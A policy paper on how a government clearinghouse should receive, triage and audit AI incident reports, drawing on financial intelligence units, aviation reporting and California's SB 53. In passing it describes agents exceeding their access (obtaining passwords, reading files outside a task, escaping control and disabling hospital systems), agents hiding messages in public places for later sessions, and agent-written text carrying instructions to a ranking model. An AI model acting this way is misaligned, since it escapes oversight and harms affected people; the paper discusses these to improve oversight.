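With only a few developers reporting, the clearinghouse should serve mainly as a filter. It should read every report, keep the reports it doesn't forward, and pass the worst cases to a separate investigator.

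### What the types of FIU suggest

Governments have set up four types of FIU, which differ in where they sit. An administrative FIU, such as FinCEN or France's Tracfin, sits in a ministry or agency outside the police. Britain has a police FIU. Luxembourg has a judicial FIU, which belongs to the prosecution service. The Dutch FIU is a hybrid, because the national police house it but it has its own legal powers and answers to the justice ministry.

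The usual argument for the administrative type is that banks share more with an office that cannot arrest anyone. Police and judicial FIUs can act faster on what they learn, for instance by freezing an account. Filing rates show little sign that banks are reluctant to report to the police. Britain, which has a police FIU, receives about 12.5 SARs a year per thousand inhabitants, and the United States, which has an administrative one, receives about 14. But banks are reporting their customers, so these figures are weak evidence of whether an AI developer would report itself to a police body.

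### The FinCEN Files and the risk of wide access

In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and more than 100 other news organisations published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs. These were under 0.02 per cent of the SARs that firms filed between 2011 and 2017. The stories showed that a bank that reports a suspicious transaction can still process and profit from it, a weakness that Taggart describes as a loophole. They also made public the names of customers in reports that banks had filed in confidence.

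A leak of AI reports could also help attackers, and the risk grows with the number of agencies that have access. If each agency independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 0.4 per cent with four agencies and 37 per cent with 464, the number that can search FinCEN's database.

A clearinghouse's own staff can leak reports even if outside access is restricted. In 2021, a senior FinCEN adviser with legitimate access to SARs was sentenced to six months in prison for giving them to a journalist. A clearinghouse should therefore avoid holding the most dangerous details. The developer could keep the exact steps of an exploit and let named officials inspect them on its premises, while the clearinghouse holds a description detailed enough for a warning.

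### Comparing possible hosts

The table gives a rough judgement of six possible hosts for a filter.

| Host | Technical skill | Secrecy | Distance from enforcement | Ability to warn the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State emergency agency (California) | Some in cybersecurity, little in AI | Good | Good | Strong |
| Financial regulator (New York) | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Moderate, mainly to firms |
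| Commerce Department's AI centre | High | Moderate | Good, but close to the White House | Moderate |
| CISA | High in cybersecurity, lower in model behaviour | Good | Good | Strong |
| Intelligence or defence office | High | Strongest | Uncertain | Weak |
| New independent body | Depends on hiring | Depends on its statute | Potentially the best | Depends on its statute |

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the AI portal through the state's cybersecurity centre. According to Cal OES, the centre also offers public bodies free membership of a network that shares information about cyber threats among state and local governments. A warning that AI agents were submitting real government forms could go out through that network the same day. Residents would learn less, because they cannot request the reports, which go to legislators and the governor, possibly with passages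 removed (CalMatters, 2025).

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, examines how California is implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The study counts how the state triages incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It concludes that the state still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

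A year earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected more bluntly in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face break-in supports both criticisms, since California's officials did not consider it reportable. Staffing may be easier to fix. One of the Carnegie study's authors has since joined Cal OES. But another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for the same few people.

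New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it has experience handling confidential notices. But it also fines firms, and its new AI office will both write the rules and receive the reports.

The federal body with the most relevant skills is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's AI centre at NIST. It cannot fine developers, which should make them more willing to talk to it. But its independence is in doubt. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Developers might worry that a report would become a political problem within hours, and the public might wonder whether the centre would publish an embarrassing warning. A statute could specify whom the centre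 reports to.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, already leads the government's work with eight sectors of critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to do the same for AI, partly because it has experience coordinating across departments. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson to expect a turf war over the role. CISA is a natural recipient for reports of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but a less obvious one for the visa applications, which the model submitted through a public form without hacking anything.

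The White House has so far chosen an intelligence official to chair the Super Intelligence Force and a defence official to design its reporting process. Their departments can keep secrets and employ good engineers, but they are poorly placed to warn a city police force or a foreign website. The War Department also buys AI, so a developer would be reporting its failures to a customer.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a mandatory system built around national security, and compares frontier AI with civil nuclear power and aviation. That system covers only incidents after deployment, so it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. An intelligence agency should get copies of the reports that concern it, but it should not be the agency that takes in all reports.

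A new independent body could have the clearest mandate, but it is the hardest to create. California's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, included a dedicated regulatory board. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the board among the provisions rejected in California's political process.

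### Separating reports from punishment

In July 2025, California's SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. By September, the legislature had changed the recipient to the Office of Emergency Services, according to a later Assembly analysis. The attorney general kept the power to seek penalties.

The best-known argument for this separation comes from American aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, set up a programme for them to report safety problems, but many pilots distrusted it. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead and removing names before passing on the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but not for accidents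 or crimes.

Part of this carries over to AI. Removing names protects pilots because there are thousands of them, but it does little for one of five AI developers whose models and test methods are recognisable. These developers therefore need a legal limit on how the government may use their reports.

Separation also makes it easier for agencies to act within their ordinary powers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing regulators could address many of the risks that incident reports uncover, perhaps without new AI-specific authority. A clearinghouse can send a report about a medical chatbot to a health regulator without regulating medicine itself.

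There are also serious arguments against separating the clearinghouse from the enforcer. An office that cannot punish anyone may be easy to ignore, and Italian banks filed noticeably more reports only after inspections that led to disciplinary action. Separate offices can also fail to share information. If the clearinghouse receives five reports of the same unrepaired fault and the enforcer sees none, a negligent developer escapes punishment. FinCEN both receives SARs and fines banks, and it still gets many filings, although banks are mostly reporting other people's conduct rather than their own.

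To reconcile these arguments, the enforcer should be able to find out whether and when a developer reported, and fine it for failing to report or for lying. Except in cases of deliberate concealment, it should not receive the developer's account of its own mistakes, so that developers can report candidly. Congress wrote a similar rule into a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to CISA, which generally bars agencies from acting against a firm solely on the basis of a report it filed, and keeps the report out of lawsuits.

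California's separation is much looser. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies" after weighing risks such as exposing trade secrets. So a cautious lawyer would assume that the enforcer will see the report.

The state may soon give developers more reason not to report. In November 2026 a report for the governor recommended widening incident reporting and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a week's complete shutdown would cost about $385 million in sales. If reporting an ambiguous event carried a 1 per cent chance of such a shutdown,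 it would add $3.85 million to the expected cost of filing, nearly four times the maximum fine for not reporting. The power may still be necessary, but a different official should hold it, under a strict legal test, and the clearinghouse should only pass on the facts.

### One incident, several offices

Suppose a developer discovers on 4 January 2027 that an agent it had lost control of has shut down a hospital's computers and injured a patient. The danger is over, so California's 24-hour rule doesn't apply. The EU's voluntary code gives the developer two days, until 6 January, to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is 7 January in New York and Illinois, and 19 January in California.

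If an incident requires four separate forms, engineers spend the first week explaining it to different officials while they are still working out what happened. The accounts will probably differ because the later ones draw on better information, and a plaintiff can present each difference as evasion.

A single form would fix most of this. The developer would file a section common to all jurisdictions by 6 January, with the date, the facts known so far, the safeguard that failed and the model's status. Short annexes would cover anything that only one jurisdiction asks for. Every office would accept a correction by 19 January without treating the first version as false. The developer would tick the laws it believes apply, so no legislature would have to adopt another's definition of an incident.

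The form should also carry one incident number that every office uses. If five developers each have 12 incidents a year and report each one to four offices, the offices will together receive 240 reports of 60 incidents. Without a shared number, anyone who adds up the offices' annual summaries will count each incident four times.

Mutual recognition goes further by letting a report to one office satisfy the duty to report to another. Under SB 53's version of this, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard is then treated as complying with California's, and it violates California law if it breaches the federal standard. This could give even voluntary federal guidance legal force for developers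 that opt in.

The drawback is that the federal standard doesn't have to require any report to California. If the state removes the duplicate duty, its own office could stop receiving incident reports. California should therefore designate a federal standard only if the federal recipient agrees to forward copies of the reports promptly.

Recognition across borders is further off. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. FIUs have a model worth copying, in which they exchange information through an international body called the Egmont Group and the recipient normally needs the sender's permission to pass it on. With a similar rule, EU officials could warn their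 American counterparts about a fault without worrying that American prosecutors would use the report.

### What Congress might change

Federal legislation could replace much of this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July 2026, would set uniform national standards for incident reporting and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size. Its sponsors want to avoid rules that differ from state to state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They drew it from the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

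In June, two of the bill's backers had published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A temporary override would be awkward for a clearinghouse. If the override covered incident reporting, California would have to keep an idle office open for three years or rebuild one afterwards, and its records would have a gap either way.

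Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would override some state laws too. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the override wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the bill's effect on state reporting duties is unclear. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would be weak in a fast-moving emergency, but requiring a court ruling keeps the decision away from whoever receives the reports.

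None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### A short decision guide

The volumes below assume that an analyst needs three hours per report and can therefore read about 500 a year.

| Expected volume and legal powers | Function | Host |
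|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 reports a year, no power to demand evidence | Filter that reads everything | Technical body without power to fine, such as CAISSI with a statute protecting its independence |
| The same volume, with power to demand logs and interview staff | Filter, plus a separate investigator for the worst cases | The same body for the filter; an independent board for investigations |
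| Many thousands of reports, mostly from companies that deploy AI | Searchable store, with a filter for urgent notices | CISA or another agency with large data systems |
| The host can also fine developers or shut models down | Filter behind a legal barrier | A separate unit whose reports the enforcement staff cannot open |
| A state office, with a federal recipient for the same incidents | Filter for local warnings | Emergency agency that receives automatic copies |

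California's volume of reports and its powers put it in the first row, though it may move to the last row if Congress acts. Until then, Cal OES is a reasonable host as long as it can hire or borrow people who understand how the models work.

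## Sorting incoming reports and deciding which to set aside

Any office that filters reports will set some aside unexamined, and eventually one of those will prove important. The law should settle in advance whether the office may do this. Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit filtered reports for years without triage authority, the legal power to rank reports, set some aside unexamined, and be held accountable for the overall policy rather than each decision.

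### Germany's FIU from 2017 to 2023

On 26 June 2017 the government moved the German FIU from the federal criminal police to the customs service. The FIU became an administrative office that would analyse reports and pass only the relevant ones to prosecutors. Until mid-November 2017 some reports came by fax and staff had to type them in, which left more than 30,000 waiting, according to a government answer in the Bundestag's *Strafrechtliche Ermittlungen gegen die Anti-Geldwäschebehörde der Bundesregierung* (2021). The FIU finished those by July 2018, but others had piled up. The Left party's parliamentary group, Linksfraktion (2019), counted 19,486 unprocessed reports at the end of January 2019.

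In 2020 the FIU began to filter reports by risk. Software checked every report against the databases available to the FIU, then looked for signs of the types of money laundering and terrorist financing the FIU had prioritized. The table's figures come from a June 2023 government answer, the Bundestag's *Unbeantwortete und weitere offene Fragen zu Missständen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*.

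| Year | Reports received | Reports matching a risk priority | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 144,005 | 25,057 | 17.4% |
| 2021 | 298,507 | 43,857 | 14.7% |
| 2022 | 337,186 | 53,411 | 15.8% |

Reports had doubled in a single year, so some such filter was unavoidable. But the law still required the FIU to analyse every report and to tell prosecutors without delay if the analysis showed a link to money laundering, terrorist financing or any other crime. Between February 2018 and January 2021, the FIU held back 238,220 of 343,614 reports (69 per cent) because it judged that they did not meet that test. It kept them in a pool and continued to compare them with new information, so it could still revive them.

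In July 2020, prosecutors in Osnabrück told the FIU that they were investigating unknown members of its staff for obstruction of justice, over eight cases that the FIU had allegedly failed to pass on as the law required. The FIU reviewed the eight cases and found nothing criminal. The inquiry later extended to the FIU's risk-based approach to filtering reports. In September 2021 the prosecutors searched the federal finance and justice ministries for correspondence about that approach, as the state justice ministry explained in the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Ermittlungen gegen Mitarbeiter der Financial Intelligence Unit* (2021). An official had earlier refused by telephone to hand over one of the letters.

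It was unclear whether FIU staff could even commit the offence. The Bundestag's research service noted that only officials whose duties include taking part in criminal proceedings can commit it, and the government maintained that the FIU's analysis came before any such proceedings.

Meanwhile, the filter was marking more reports as relevant than the analysts could finish. In February 2022 the head of the FIU, Christof Schulte, told parliament's finance committee that there was no backlog. Freshfields' *How the FIU's innovation and risk-based approach are tackling money laundering* (2022) reports that he credited the risk-based approach and a new AI system. The finance ministry knew there was a backlog by 26 August and told the committee on 24 October, according to a later Bundestag paper. The FIU had not finished 100,963 reports that its filter had marked as relevant since January 2020, and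 another 188,860 had an unclear status, for a total of 289,823. Money Laundering Bulletin's *German FIU chief resigns as SARs stack up* reports that Schulte resigned on 15 December, a week after the government confirmed that the FIU had not told international assessors about the backlog.

The ministry regularly received figures on completed work and saw nothing odd in them. The FIU had repeatedly said in public that valuable reports went straight into in-depth analysis, and the ministry concluded that no backlog could arise. But a report can enter analysis and stay there for two years. An office's supervisors should therefore ask for the number of unfinished reports and the age of the oldest one.

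By 31 May 2023 the FIU had sent prosecutors 27,091 of the 289,823 reports, or 9.3 per cent. Of these, 10,200 concerned money laundering, 16,891 concerned other crimes, and none concerned terrorist financing. The police had been able to search FIU data directly since August 2022, and 1,120 of the first 1,135 reports they opened came from the backlog. That proportion overstates the backlog's value, because the police had little reason to search for reports the FIU had already sent them, but some of the unfinished reports were clearly of interest to investigators.

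Most of the reports the FIU forwarded late concerned crimes it regarded as outside its main job. Prosecutors expected the FIU to look for every kind of crime, as the law required, but it concentrated on money laundering and terrorism.

The government changed the law in November 2023. Its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der risikobasierten Arbeitsweise der Zentralstelle für Finanztransaktionsuntersuchungen* (2023), argued that the criminal inquiries had created considerable legal uncertainty for staff, who should not regularly risk prosecution for doing their jobs. The FIU now looks for other crimes only when they are connected to possible laundering or terrorist financing. The government expected this to save about €8 million a year on some 63,000 reports, or €127 each.

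The new *Gesetz zur Stärkung der risikobasierten Arbeitsweise der Zentralstelle für Finanztransaktionsuntersuchungen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023) requires the FIU to match the depth of its analysis to the risk and lets it use scoring software. According to the bill's explanatory notes, the FIU may stop after the automatic checks, and the scoring need not catch every conceivable risk. In return, the FIU must consult law enforcement and the intelligence services about the scoring criteria and test the system regularly, including on a random sample. The finance ministry must brief a confidential parliamentary panel at least every six months. Prosecutors will probably receive fewer cases, because the government wanted to relieve the FIU of work on other crimes.

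An AI office should be able to read every report that frontier developers send, but pursuing a report takes much longer than reading it. Developers with good writing software could double their filings as quickly as German banks did. Before that happens, the office needs permission to set reports aside after reading them.

### Reports that start a clock

Even an office with triage authority can lose control of its priorities if the law attaches deadlines to the wrong reports. In Britain, for example, when a firm files a "defence against money laundering" request to get a legal defence before a suspicious transaction, the National Crime Agency has seven working days to refuse. If the agency doesn't reply, the firm may proceed, and if it refuses, the firm must normally wait another 31 days while investigators decide whether to freeze the money.

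The 57,666 requests in 2024–25 average about 230 per working day. If each took the full seven working days, about 1,600 would be open at any time. The other 93 per cent of British SARs have no such deadline, so an analyst who has to choose will take a request over an ordinary SAR, even if the request concerns a small balance in an account the bank wants to close and the ordinary SAR describes a large fraud.

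The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reviewed the system in 2019 and recommended keeping these requests but giving firms a more structured form and better guidance on what counts as suspicion. Ministers have since tried to remove the most trivial requests. A bank may now let payments below £3,000 through on a suspicious account without asking; before 2023 the limit was £250. Ministers had good reason to keep the procedure, because money can leave the country in minutes and the requests account for a large part of the assets that SARs help to deny to criminals.

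Germany has a similar rule, under which a bank must hold a suspicious payment for a short period while the authorities decide what to do. Banks file many reports because a customer has just ordered a payment, so a large share of reports became legally urgent. According to the Bundestag bill, these included cases with no other reason to be prioritised. The FIU and the prosecutors often worked on the same case at the same time, and neither had enough time to analyse it properly. Under the 2023 law, the FIU can agree criteria with law enforcement for deciding which of these cases it will analyse before the deadline and which it will pass on after a simpler check.

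Officials also have to account for missed deadlines, however small the sum. kleineAnfragen's *Aufarbeitung von Missständen bei der Bekämpfung von Geldwäsche und Terrorfinanzierung* lists a case in which a bank stopped a payment of €708.49 in June 2018 and the FIU took 57 days to send the report to the state police. By January 2021 the government had counted 30 such cases that the FIU had passed on late, worth about €899,000 and £74,200, but nobody had kept statistics on how the delay to more than 30,000 ordinary reports had affected criminal cases.

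SB 53 rightly sets deadlines for the developer and not for the office. A legislature could easily impose one on the office by, for example, allowing a developer to restart a paused model unless the office objects within ten days. Suppose an office can handle ten reports a week and receives 14, of which six are restart requests. It handles those six first to meet the deadline, then four of the other eight, leaving four unread each week. After a year it has 208 unread reports, none of them restart requests. If a restart rule is necessary, the model should stay paused until the office approves the restart, and a separate team should handle the requests.

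### Reports that nobody can sort

The CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material, shows how sorting can fail because reports are incomplete. Online platforms that find such material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes the reports to the police. The CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023.

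In 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study based on interviews with police officers, platform staff and employees of the centre. Officers said they had too many reports, but their main difficulty was deciding which to pursue. Two reports may each describe a person uploading one image, and only an investigation will show that one of those people is abusing a child. Platforms often left out information that would have helped, partly because they had put too little engineering work into their reporting. For example, if a platform did not state that an employee had viewed the file, the police might need a warrant to open it.

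AI companies have since added to the problem. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had filed hundreds of thousands of reports in the previous year about suspected abuse material in data it had collected to train AI models. Amazon did not say where the material came from, and the centre said it could not act on the reports. Amazon had set its detection software to flag too much rather than too little, so many of the reports were probably false alarms. This is defensive filing by an AI developer, and it produced more reports than any office could read. But the reports concerned other people's crimes, so they do not show that developers would be as eager to report their own failures.

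### What the first notice should contain

SB 53 requires a report to give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. An official can hardly rank such a report, because it doesn't have to show whether the danger is over or who else is exposed. The table lists the information the office needs to sort reports, beyond what the short report on a control incident already contains.

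| Field | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Is the agent still running, or does it still have access to anything? | Whether someone must act today |
| Outside systems and people affected, and whether the developer has told them | Whom the office must call |
| Model and version, and the tools it was using | Which earlier reports might match |
| Third-party software or service that contributed | Whether other developers are exposed |
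| Number of similar events found, and how much activity the developer searched | Whether 20 events are a pattern or the result of a thorough search |
| Logs saved, and whether the agent could have altered them | How far to trust the account |
| Shared incident number and a contact who can answer questions | How quickly the office can fill a gap |

Each answer should carry the label "confirmed", "suspected" or "not yet known". The last label matters because people who must fill in a field will enter something even when they don't know the answer. German firms had to enter the exact amount and country of origin of each suspicious transaction, yet the government could not give the total value of the backlog. According to the Bundestag answer of June 2023, firms often put something other than the required information in the mandatory fields, so the software accepted the reports but nobody could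 analyse them reliably.

A developer that marks a field "not yet known" should give a date by which it expects to know. SB 53 allows developers to amend a report when they learn more, but doesn't require them to. Most fields on the form should offer fixed choices, with room for free text. Incident databases classify events in several incompatible ways, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that without a standard classification it is hard to compare triage between companies or countries. They also point out that when categories are built around one generation of technology, most new incidents soon end up under "other", so the office should revise its choices every year and record how the old ones map to the new.

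### From notice to decision

The procedure has five steps.

1. Software checks that the notice is complete. If the agent is still active, or somebody outside is still in danger, the software alerts a duty officer immediately and the remaining steps wait.
2. Software looks for matches, first by incident number and then by model, tool, affected system and type of failure.
3. An analyst reads the report and scores it for severity and novelty.
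4. The score points to one of four outcomes: act now, ask for more, hold or set aside.
5. The duty officer, whose name goes on the record, accepts the outcome or overrules it in either direction and writes a sentence explaining why.

When matching reports, the office should distinguish duplicates from separate events that involve the same failure. Four reports of the same event, sent to four offices, are duplicates and should share one file. Reports of the same failure at two developers are the most valuable thing the office can find. The office should link those reports and raise their priority, but not merge them, because that would hide the repeated failure. With 400 reports a year, there are 79,800 possible pairs. If the software wrongly links one pair in 200, staff will have about 400 false links to reject, which takes 13 hours a year at two minutes each. The office can therefore use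 software that links reports too readily.

Severity runs from 0, for an event with no effect outside the test environment, to 4, for a death or an agent that nobody can stop. Novelty also runs from 0, for a known fault with a working fix, to 4, for something unlike anything on file. The analyst adds the two scores. A total of 5 or more means act now, 3 or 4 means hold, and 2 or less means set aside. A severity of 4 always means act now, however familiar the event.

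Often the analyst won't know enough to give a single total and should write down the lowest and highest plausible totals instead. If both lead to the same decision, the office need not ask for more information, because it wouldn't change the outcome. Otherwise, the office asks only the questions it needs answered to decide.

A held report has a review date and a stated reason to reopen it. A report that the office sets aside has neither, but it stays searchable and is still matched against other reports. Four invented reports show the difference.

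| Report | Severity | Novelty | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During a test, an agent obtained an administrator's password at an outside hosting company; the developer doesn't know whether it still works | 3 | 2 | 5 | Act now: telephone the company |
| An agent read internal files outside its task; the report doesn't say which files | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 to 5 | Ask which files they were and whether anything left the network; reply due in two days |
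| An agent left notes in a public code repository so that later sessions could continue its work | 1 | 3 | 4 | Hold for six months, or until another developer reports something similar |
| An agent overspent its daily budget by $40 because of a known fault in a payment tool; the developer has installed the fix | 1 | 0 | 1 | Set aside |

The notes in the repository and the $40 overspend have the same severity, so a ranking by harm alone would rank them equally. Suppose that seven weeks later a second developer finds its agents leaving messages on an old discussion forum. The software links this report to the held report about the repository notes. A match between developers adds two points, which raises the held report's total from 4 to 6. The office then asks every developer to search for agents that store messages in public places. OpenAI's agents were using a dormant wiki to store messages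 in the spring of 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

The numbers in this score are a starting point, and no study has tested them. The duty officer's decisions are the quickest way to correct them. If the officer raises 40 reports in a year and 25 of those lead to action, the score is missing something the officer can see. If almost none do, the officer may be too cautious.

### Software that ranks reports

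A language model could score every report within seconds, and an office that suddenly received 40,000 reports would have little alternative to using one. The German law allows scoring software but forbids self-learning systems that can judge by themselves how dangerous a person is, and an official must approve each case that goes to prosecutors. That official will probably notice if the software has wrongly selected a report. Wrongly rejected reports are more worrying because no official has to read them, and the random sample is the main protection against that error.

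Software that ranks AI incident reports would have some weaknesses of its own. If it learned from past decisions, it would tend to give low scores to failures unlike any the office had acted on before, which the novelty criterion is meant to catch. Developers would probably draft their reports with language models, and could learn by trial and error which wording scores low. Reports also quote text written by AI agents, which might contain instructions to the ranking model. The best ranking model may well come from one of the companies whose reports it ranks.

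The office can look for such errors without waiting for a disaster. It could take 50 old reports that proved important, rewrite them in different styles and run them through the software. If the software sets aside five, its miss rate on known kinds of failure is about 10 per cent, although with so few tests the true figure could be from 3 to 22 per cent. The office could also run two models from different companies and have an analyst read every report they disagree on. A sudden fall in one developer's average score is another warning sign, since it may reflect better writing rather than better safety.

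None of these tests would reveal a kind of failure that is missing from both the models and the old files. Software should therefore only suggest a score and a reading order at first, especially since a few hundred reports are not many to read. The office should let software set reports aside unread only when staff can no longer keep up, and never when a report mentions a death, stolen model weights or an agent still at large.

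### What the law should say

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to "review" developers' reports. Its reporting section doesn't specify how thorough a review must be, and it gives the office no express power to set a report aside, question a developer or require it to keep its logs. If an ignored report later proved important, a legislator could argue that the office had breached a duty to examine it properly. German officials were in a similar position before 2023, although prosecutors are much less likely to get involved in California.

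A better statute would allow the office to rank reports under a written policy and to do nothing further with those that rank low. It should define the office's main job, so that nobody can later blame the office for failing to look for something else. The office should publish the policy's general criteria and keep the details of any scoring software confidential, as German law permits, because a developer that knows the exact rules can tailor its reports to them.

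The office also needs enough evidence to sort a report. The law should require a developer to answer the office's questions by a fixed date and to preserve the relevant logs from the moment it discovers the event. One year is a sensible minimum for keeping the logs, since a report on hold for six months may become important only when a second one arrives. The separate investigator should conduct any full investigation, with interviews and complete records. The office must be free to pass a case to that investigator, and to warn anyone in danger, without first asking the developer or a minister.

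The statute should protect staff who follow the policy for setting reports aside in good faith and turn out to be wrong. American officials already have broad protection from lawsuits over decisions that the law leaves to their discretion, so the statute mainly has to make clear that setting a report aside is such a decision. The protection should not cover an official who hides a report, alters a score to please a developer or ignores the policy. The head of the office should answer for the policy before a legislative committee twice a year, in private where necessary, much as the German finance ministry now does.

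### Checking the reports that the office set aside

Denying the office authority to triage would not stop it from ignoring a warning of a catastrophe, though many people will find it intolerable that it could lawfully do so. Germany's law required its financial intelligence unit to analyse every report, and nearly 290,000 still ended up unfinished or in an unclear state, without anyone having decided that they were unimportant. The office can measure how often its triage decisions are wrong.

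The office estimates how often it wrongly sets reports aside by having someone else fully examine a random sample of them. Suppose this auditor reads 200 and finds none that the office should have pursued. If the office should have pursued a share *p* of all the reports it set aside, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)^200. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.5 per cent, so the office can say with 95 per cent confidence that it should have pursued no more than about 1.5 per cent of those reports. When an audit finds no such reports, dividing three by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit.

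A percentage of missed reports that is reassuring in a small office can mean thousands of misses in a large one. Applied to the 238,220 reports that the German FIU had held back by January 2021, a limit of 1.5 per cent would still allow for some 3,500 mistakes. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, an auditor would have to read about 3,000 reports without finding a miss. If an AI office that sets aside only 300 reports a year audits 200 of them and finds no misses, it can be 95 per cent confident that it missed no more than two, because only 100 remain unexamined. It could also audit all 300.

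The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a missed warning when reading one. If the auditor catches only half, the limit for a large office doubles to about 3 per cent. The office can estimate the share the auditor catches by mixing in some reports that it did pursue, with the original scores removed, and counting how many the auditor picks out. Someone from outside the office should do at least part of the reading, since colleagues who share the same assumptions tend to overlook the same things.

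Sampling works poorly for the rarest and worst events. If two of the 300 reports are serious warnings, a sample of 30 has only a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Reports with a high severity score but a low total should therefore always get a second reading. If the auditor finds one miss in 200, the limit rises to about 2.4 per cent, and the office should reopen every report that resembles the one it missed.

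## Estimating the workload, the staff and the budget

Sorting, second readings and audits take staff time, and a government has to fund the office before anyone knows how many reports will arrive. A simple model can be used to estimate how many analysts the office would need from a guess about the number of reports.

### From reports to analysts

Suppose that every report takes one hour to sort, one in ten also needs 20 hours of analysis, and one in a hundred needs a 400-hour investigation on top. The average is then:

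1 + (0.1 × 20) + (0.01 × 400) = 7 hours per report

An analyst has about 1,500 working hours a year after leave, training and meetings. If the office commits 80 per cent of that time to reports, each analyst has 1,200 hours and can handle about 171 reports. The table assumes that an analyst costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overheads.

| Reports a year | Hours of work | Analysts needed | Cost |
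|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 0.3 | $88,000 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 12 | $3.5 million |
| 50,000 | 350,000 | 292 | $87.5 million |

All these inputs are assumptions, and no AI office has run long enough to test them. The number of reports matters most, because plausible guesses differ by a factor of 1,000. For a given number of reports, the next most important input is the share that needs an investigation. Doubling that share from 1 to 2 per cent raises the workload by 57 per cent, whereas doubling the sorting time raises it by 14 per cent. Software that halved the sorting time would reduce the workload by 7 per cent.

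The number of reports and the share that deserve an investigation also depend on each other. A law that covers only severe events will produce few reports, but a large share of them will deserve an investigation. If 10 out of 50 do, the office needs about 3.5 analysts instead of 0.3.

If a separate body investigates the worst cases, the clearinghouse keeps only the sorting and analysis, which take an average of three hours per report. At 80 per cent utilisation, an analyst could handle 400 reports a year.

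A small office also needs enough people to answer urgent calls at any hour. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or the time of almost six analysts. Letting staff take urgent calls at home is cheaper, but with fewer than six people, each would be on call more often than one week in six. The office therefore needs about six people, however few reports it gets, unless it can use another agency's duty desk. At seven hours a report, six people could handle about 1,000 reports a year.

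### Why analysts need spare time

A finance ministry may ask why the office should leave a fifth of its analysts' time uncommitted. The reason is that reports arrive irregularly, and an analyst who is always busy has no time to catch up after a bad week. In the simplest model of a queue, one analyst takes reports in order of arrival, and the average wait depends on ρ, the share of the analyst's time that is committed:

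average wait ÷ average handling time = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

The answer is 4 when 80 per cent of the analyst's time is committed and 19 when 95 per cent is, so each report waits almost five times as long at the higher level.

A larger team keeps waits shorter at the same utilisation because each report goes to whichever analyst is free first. With 12 analysts sharing one queue, the average wait is about 0.15 handling times at 80 per cent utilisation and 1.3 at 95 per cent. Small offices therefore need proportionally more spare time than large ones.

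The simple formula also assumes that handling times vary only moderately, but in the workload model 90 per cent of reports take one hour, 9 per cent take 21 and 1 per cent take 421. A more general formula multiplies the wait by (1 + C²) ÷ 2, where C is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its average. Here C² is 36, so the wait is 18.5 times as long as the simple formula predicts. If one analyst at 80 per cent load handled everything in order of arrival, the average report would wait 518 working hours, or about four months. Most of that delay comes from reports waiting behind an investigation.

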